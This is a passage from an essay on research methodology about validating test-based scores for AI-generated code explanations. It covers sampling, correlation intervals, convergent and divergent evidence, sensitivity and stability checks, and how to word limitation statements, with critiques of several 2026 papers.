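2. The researchers divide the explanations into groups, called strata, by test score. They can divide them further by who wrote the explanation or by a judge's rating.
3. They choose explanations at random within each group, for a total of perhaps 50.
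4. People rate these for readability, or developers use them in a timed task.
5. The researchers weight each group's result by the group's share of all 500 explanations.

Three raters would need 12.5 hours for 50 explanations. Timed tasks would take 100 hours under the earlier assumptions, which is expensive but possible.

The weighting matters when researchers sample some groups more heavily than others. Suppose 400 explanations pass the tests and 100 fail, and people rate 25 from each group. The average readability rating is 4.0 in the passing group and 3.0 in the failing group. The plain average of the sample is 3.5, but the correct estimate for all 500 explanations, 80% of which passed, is 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 3.8.

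Equal groups may be a poor choice anyway. Tests can't distinguish between accurate explanations that differ in readability, so most of the useful human judgements will be about explanations that pass. If readability has little to do with test scores, dividing the explanations by test score also won't make the estimate of average readability more precise, though dividing them by judge rating or length might.

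The sample can also correct a judge's bias, but only if the correction is calculated separately for groups in which the bias differs. For example, if half of the sample were human-written Java summaries and half were GPT-4-turbo's own, GPT-4-turbo's fluency and understandability ratings in Crupi and colleagues' study would be too high by an average of 0.47 points. Subtracting 0.47 from every rating would correct the overall average but leave the gap between the writers at 0.53 points instead of 1.11. The researchers would need a separate correction for each writer.

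A sample of 50 is also too small to show how closely test scores track readability. Suppose the correlation between test scores and people's ratings in a simple random sample of 50 explanations is 0.4. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval converts the correlation *r* to a value *z* whose sampling distribution is close to normal:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(\frac{1+r}{1-r}\right), \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

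For *r* = 0.4 and *n* = 50, *z* is 0.424 and the standard error is 0.146. The interval for *z* is therefore 0.424 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or 0.138 to 0.710, which converts back to correlations of about 0.14 to 0.61.

At the lower end of the interval, test scores would account for about 2% of the variation in people's ratings, which would make them nearly useless as a guide to readability. At the upper end, they would account for about 37%, enough to make them a reasonable screening tool. Narrowing the interval to about 0.3 to 0.5 would require rating roughly 275 explanations, which would take about 69 hours.

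The interval covers only sampling uncertainty. If the researchers choose explanations for their very high or very low test scores, the unweighted correlation will usually be larger than it would be across all 500. Short, simple functions can also inflate the correlation, because their explanations tend to be both easier to read and easier to turn back into code. Comparing several explanations of the same function avoids this second problem and is closer to the choice a team makes when it picks one explanation to publish.

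A correlation between test scores and readability in one set of explanations may not hold in another, even if the sample is large. In a set with many vague or careless explanations, the less accurate ones may also be less readable. But if a newer model's explanations nearly all pass, the test scores will hardly vary and can't predict which ones people will find readable. The researchers would then need a new sample of human ratings.

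## How should a study report the limits of its explanation score?

Few research teams will collect new human ratings for every model they test, so many will publish a test-based score with little or no evidence that developers find the explanations readable or useful. They can still report the score accurately if they claim only what it supports.

### Wording the claim

Suppose a reader model rebuilds more functions from a new system's explanations than from an older system's. The study could report, to use invented figures, "Given our system's explanations, GPT-5-mini rebuilt 62% of 400 Python functions well enough to pass their tests, compared with 54% given the older system's." That would be more accurate than "Our system writes better explanations."

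The longer sentence gives the reader model, the kind of code, and the size of the difference. It also avoids "better", which people could take to mean clearer or more helpful. It would still be true if a later experiment found that developers preferred the older system's explanations.

Reviewers who have read the method may know that "better" in the short version means a higher score, but other readers may not. Some developers will read only the abstract, and other researchers may copy the number into their own tables. A limit that appears only under threats to validity won't reach these readers.

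A study can most easily state the limit in the metric's name, because the name usually stays with the number. Readers are more likely to mistake a score for a measure of readability if it is called "explanation quality" than if it is called "rebuild rate". In *From Issues to Insights*, Pöttgen, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer questions about Mattermost, a messaging platform, using discussions from its issue tracker. One of them, Granite 3.1, also judged all the answers, and the researchers called one of its scores "Answer Helpfulness". A model called Zephyr got a perfect 1.00 for helpfulness, although its answers agreed least with the reference answers (0.68). The researchers say the helpfulness scores suggest that people would find the explanations useful in practice, but they didn't ask any users.

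A study should mention the reader model and the tests in its abstract, and state each limit in the results section next to the comparison it affects. For example, if two systems both score 98%, the study should state that the tests couldn't distinguish them, which doesn't mean their explanations are equally good.

Gren would put most of these limits in the method section. He argues that if researchers describe their method clearly enough, the threats to validity will be obvious and needn't be repeated at the end. But he also cites research in which people judged a study's validity partly by whether they liked its conclusions. Readers who like the conclusion may not look for problems in the method, so it is safer to word the conclusion narrowly.

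### Three limitation statements from 2026

Two of the following statements are about explanations that researchers assessed without test-based scores, and the third is about tests of program repairs, not explanations. But the same problem arises in all three papers, which is how to get from a convenient measurement to a claim about people.

Pöttgen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores inherit the judge model's biases, but they defend automated scoring for its "consistency, scalability, and reproducibility". They point out that human raters are subjective and often disagree, and they leave human evaluation to future work. Readers therefore know that the model may have distorted the scores, but they still can't tell whether the scores measure usefulness, since a judge can be consistently wrong.

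Scalability also mattered little in this study, because the main comparison had only ten questions. At five minutes per answer, one person could have rated all 50 answers, one from each of the five models for each question, in about four hours.

In the abstract, Pöttgen and colleagues report 90% alignment with human-written explanations, but only two of the five models averaged 0.90. The other three scored between 0.68 and 0.82. The abstract also doesn't mention that a model judged the alignment or that there were ten questions.

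Lucas, Gheyi and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Gemini 3 for Detecting Natural Language Test Smells*, are more explicit about usefulness. A test smell is a flaw in the written instructions that human testers follow, such as a vague step. Gemini looked for smells in Ubuntu's test instructions and explained each one. The researchers judged how useful each explanation was by checking whether it cited words that matched the smell's definition, and they call this check "a proxy for practical usefulness rather than a direct measure of developer benefit".

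That limitation statement is good because it names both what the researchers measured and what readers might mistake it for. But it leaves out that the prompt told Gemini to cite the exact words that triggered each label, so the check measured, at least in part, whether Gemini followed instructions. In the abstract, the researchers call the explanations "actionable" without any such qualification.

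In one of their examples, an explanation would pass the check, but acting on it might not help testers. A step told testers to open Ubuntu's search screen and launch LibreOffice Writer by pressing a key and typing "writer". Gemini labelled this an "Eager Action", a test smell in which one step contains several actions, and correctly listed the verbs. However, Lucas and colleagues also describe an experiment with 30 participants in which this smell didn't slow testers down when the grouped actions depended on one another. The actions in this step do depend on one another, so splitting them might not help anyone.

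In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) studied a system that shortens patches written by coding agents. They write, "We scope correctness claims to the evaluated resolution outcome." They acknowledge that passing the benchmark's tests doesn't prove a patch correct, and they call patch size a proxy for review effort. Readers therefore know what "resolved" means and that nobody measured review time.

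Despite the statement, a sentence in the abstract misleadingly combines results from two settings as if one had achieved both. In the first setting, the system replaced every patch with its shortened version. This reduced the average patch size from 242.14% above that of the developers' own patches to 4.24% above, but one of the four coding systems tested resolved four fewer issues. In the second, the system kept the original patch whenever the shortened one failed the tests. All four coding systems then resolved more issues, up to 42 more, but their patches were on average 18.55% larger than the developers'. The abstract reports the 4.24% from the first setting together with the gain of 42 from the second.

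The second setting seems to have used the same tests to choose between the two patches and to decide whether the issue counted as resolved, because no coding system lost a resolved issue. Two chances to pass the same tests can raise the number of resolved issues even if shortening doesn't make patches more correct. Readers need to know this to interpret the gain of 42.

### Convergent and divergent evidence

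Researchers who want to claim more than a rebuild rate can check whether it correlates with other measures of the same construct (convergent evidence) and only weakly with measures of different constructs (divergent evidence).

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, used this method on explanations of a language model's internal workings. Each explanation was a "concept", an internal pattern that responds to related words, such as "north", "west" and "eastern". They measured a concept's faithfulness by how much the model's output changed when they altered the pattern, and its readability by how similar in meaning the words were. That readability measure has little to do with how well an explanation of code is written, but their procedure is still useful for code.

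They first checked each measure's reliability, or whether it gives consistent results, and dropped four that scored below 0.9 on repeated runs or across different parts of the data. One of these was a language model's score. It correlated with people's ratings about as well as the best measure they kept (0.54 and 0.56), but it changed too much from run to run.

They then arranged the remaining correlations in a multitrait-multimethod table, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. The table shows whether measures of the same construct agree more with one another than with measures of something else. The faithfulness measures correlated at about 0.5 with one another on average, but only at 0.0 to 0.3 with the readability measures. Faithfulness measures that shared part of their procedure agreed more closely than the others, so some of the agreement probably came from the shared procedure.

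For code explanations, a small table could cover two constructs, each measured once with a model and once with people. The numbers here are invented. Those in parentheses are reliabilities, and the rest are correlations across 200 explanations.

| | Rebuild rate | People's accuracy check | Judge's readability rating | People's readability rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild rate | (0.90) | | | |
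| People's accuracy check | 0.62 | (0.85) | | |
| Judge's readability rating | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.92) | |
| People's readability rating | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.55 | (0.80) |

The correlation of 0.62 is convergent evidence that the rebuild rate measures behavioural alignment, because people who checked each statement against the code reached similar results. The correlation of 0.12 is divergent evidence, which supports the claim that the rebuild rate measures something other than readability. It also means the researchers can't cite a higher rebuild rate as evidence that their explanations are easier to read.

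The 0.35 may be higher than the 0.12 because the rebuild rate and the judge's rating both depend on language models. The 0.30 may arise because people who find an error in an explanation also rate its readability lower.

Scores from two reader models would be poor convergent evidence if the study used the same tests for both. Any error that the tests missed would raise both scores, so the scores could be close to each other and both be too high.

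A low correlation can also come from noise. Random error shrinks a correlation according to the reliability of both measures:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Suppose the reader model writes only one program per explanation, so the rebuild rate has a reliability of 0.25, and people's readability ratings have a reliability of 0.64. A true correlation of 0.50 would then appear as 0.50 × √(0.25 × 0.64) = 0.20. The researchers might conclude that the score has little to do with readability, when unreliable measurement has lowered the correlation.

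Even if the correlation were 0.60 instead of 0.12, it wouldn't prove that the rebuild rate measures readability, because the clearest explanations might also be the most accurate. To separate the effects of clarity and accuracy, researchers have to change one and hold the other constant.

### Sensitivity and stability

Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, describe two checks that work this way. Their system builds metrics for new tasks from a small amount of human feedback. To test a metric, they have a language model make some outputs worse and rewrite others without changing their quality. Sensitivity is the share of outputs whose score falls when the quality gets worse. Stability is 1 minus the average change in score when the quality stays the same:

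$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[s_{\text{worse}}^{(i)} < s_{\text{orig}}^{(i)}\big]$$

$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|s_{\text{orig}}^{(i)} - s_{\text{same}}^{(i)}\big|$$

Here *N* is the number of outputs, *s* is a score scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the bold **1** is 1 if the score fell and 0 otherwise. Suppose researchers put an error into each of 50 accurate explanations, and the rebuild rate falls for 41 of them. Sensitivity is 41/50 = 0.82. If harmless rewording changes the rate by an average of 0.06, up or down, stability is 0.94.

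Researchers should report both stability and sensitivity, because a useless metric can do well on one of them. A metric that gives every explanation the same score has perfect stability and zero sensitivity. One that assigns random scores between 0 and 1 has a sensitivity of about 0.5, because the second score is lower half the time. Its stability is about 0.67, because two such scores differ by a third on average. A stability of 0.7 is therefore close to what random scoring would produce.

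Sensitivity counts a drop of 0.01 the same as a drop of 0.9. If the reader model's programs vary from run to run, an edit with no real effect can lower the score almost half the time. It helps to report the average size of the drop as well.

The value of a sensitivity check also depends on the kind of error it introduces. Pöttgen and colleagues shuffled the reference answers so that they no longer matched the questions, and the judge's scores for agreement with those answers fell from 0.68–0.90 to 0.03–0.23. This shows that the judge could usually detect an answer to a completely different question, but not that it would detect a file limit of 500 MB in place of 50 MB, the kind of error the researchers gave as a reason for rejecting word-overlap metrics. For a code explanation, a realistic check would remove the word "distinct" from "second-largest distinct value".

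Whether an edit counts as harmless depends on what the score is meant to measure. Ryan and colleagues include reordering among the edits that can preserve quality, but an awkward order counts as damage for a readability score. A study could therefore report that errors lowered its rebuild rate by an average of 0.60 and awkward ordering lowered it by 0.01. These results would be stronger evidence than the correlations in the table because the study would compare each explanation with an altered version of itself.

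### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that agreement with people does not prove that a metric works. The paper is about language models that label social-science texts, for example by marking whether a comment expresses moral concern about suffering. (Social scientists call these labels "codes"; they are not computer code.) A model might choose the right label because a comment contains words like "harm" and "suffering", not because the writer expresses moral concern. Its labels would often match people's, but it would also label a clinical report of an injury as moral concern.

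People can make the same mistake as the model. Pita describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were to each other. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but each correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the couple had actually exchanged contact details. Both treated negative words as signs of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction.

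If people find most short explanations easier to read, a judge of code explanations could agree with them fairly well just by counting words. Researchers can test for this by choosing pairs in which the shorter explanation is harder to understand, for example because it is full of undefined abbreviations. A judge that still prefers the shorter explanation is probably responding to length.

Pita proposes splitting a construct into yes-or-no questions, requiring the model to quote the text that supports each answer, and combining the answers with a published rule. For the function that returns the second-largest distinct value, one question could be whether the explanation covers ties for first place. Explanation B, "Returns the second-largest value in the list", contains nothing a judge could quote to support a yes. This method would make mistakes easier to find, but a model can reach its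 answer some other way and then quote a suitable phrase. Pita accepts that a process people can inspect may still be the wrong one, and he leaves a full demonstration to a later paper.

Why a judge agrees with people matters less if a team only wants to predict what people will do. If the judge reliably predicts which explanations reviewers will reject, the team can use it to sort explanations even if it only counts words. But its predictions may become unreliable when a new model writes explanations that are short but confusing. A paper that claims to measure readability needs stronger evidence than agreement with reviewers.

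### What to report

A study that uses a test-based explanation score should report:

1. The intended construct and reader, such as behavioural alignment for developers new to the project. If a language model was the only reader in the study, the paper should make that clear.
2. The omitted qualities that people might assume the score covers, usually readability and usefulness.
3. The reader model, its version and its sampling settings. Ryan and colleagues write that their metrics correlate with human ratings better than all the alternatives on all five tasks. That is true with one model, Qwen3-32B. With GPT-4o-mini, the correlation for travel plans was −0.03, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary model judge.
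4. The visible context, meaning everything the reader model received besides the explanation, including the function's name.
5. The no-explanation baseline, next to the pass rate with the explanation. Lift alone doesn't reveal either rate.
6. The adequacy of the tests, including which kinds of input they cover, how many deliberately faulty programs they reject, and any known gaps.
7. The human sample, including who took part, how the researchers chose them or their material, and what they did. Lucas and colleagues report that one author labelled 103 of 2,618 test steps, so readers can judge how much weight the labels deserve. If nobody took part, the paper should state that too.
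8. The conclusions that the results don't support, especially the ones that readers are most likely to draw.

A study should report these details where they affect how readers interpret the score. The metric's name and the abstract should make clear what the score measures, the method section should describe the model and context, and the baseline should appear next to the score. Gren, who proposes a longer checklist for planning research, points out that reducing one threat to validity can increase another, so no study can remove them all. A limitations paragraph is most useful if it focuses on the problems that could change the conclusion.

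Here is how such a paragraph might read for a study of `pick`, the function that returns the second-largest distinct value. The study, its reader model and its figures are invented.

> The rebuild rate measures whether an explanation describes the tested behaviour of `pick` accurately enough for one language model, R-2 (version of 3 March 2026), to rewrite the function. R-2 saw only the explanation and the line `def pick(scores):`, and wrote 20 programs from each explanation. With Explanation A, 19 programs passed all ten tests, compared with none for B, 20 for C, 19 for D and none without an explanation. Two of the tests include a tie for first place, but none uses a list with fewer than two distinct values, which makes `pick` crash, so the score can't show whether an explanation describes that case correctly. Two programmers compared every statement with the code and found one error, the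 missing word "distinct" in B. They couldn't verify the reason that D gives for ignoring ties, because it isn't in the code. Our results support correcting B before anyone relies on it, but they don't show that C is as easy to read as A. They also don't show that any of the explanations would help a developer, because no developers used them to do a task. We tested one function and one reader model, so the rates may be different for others.
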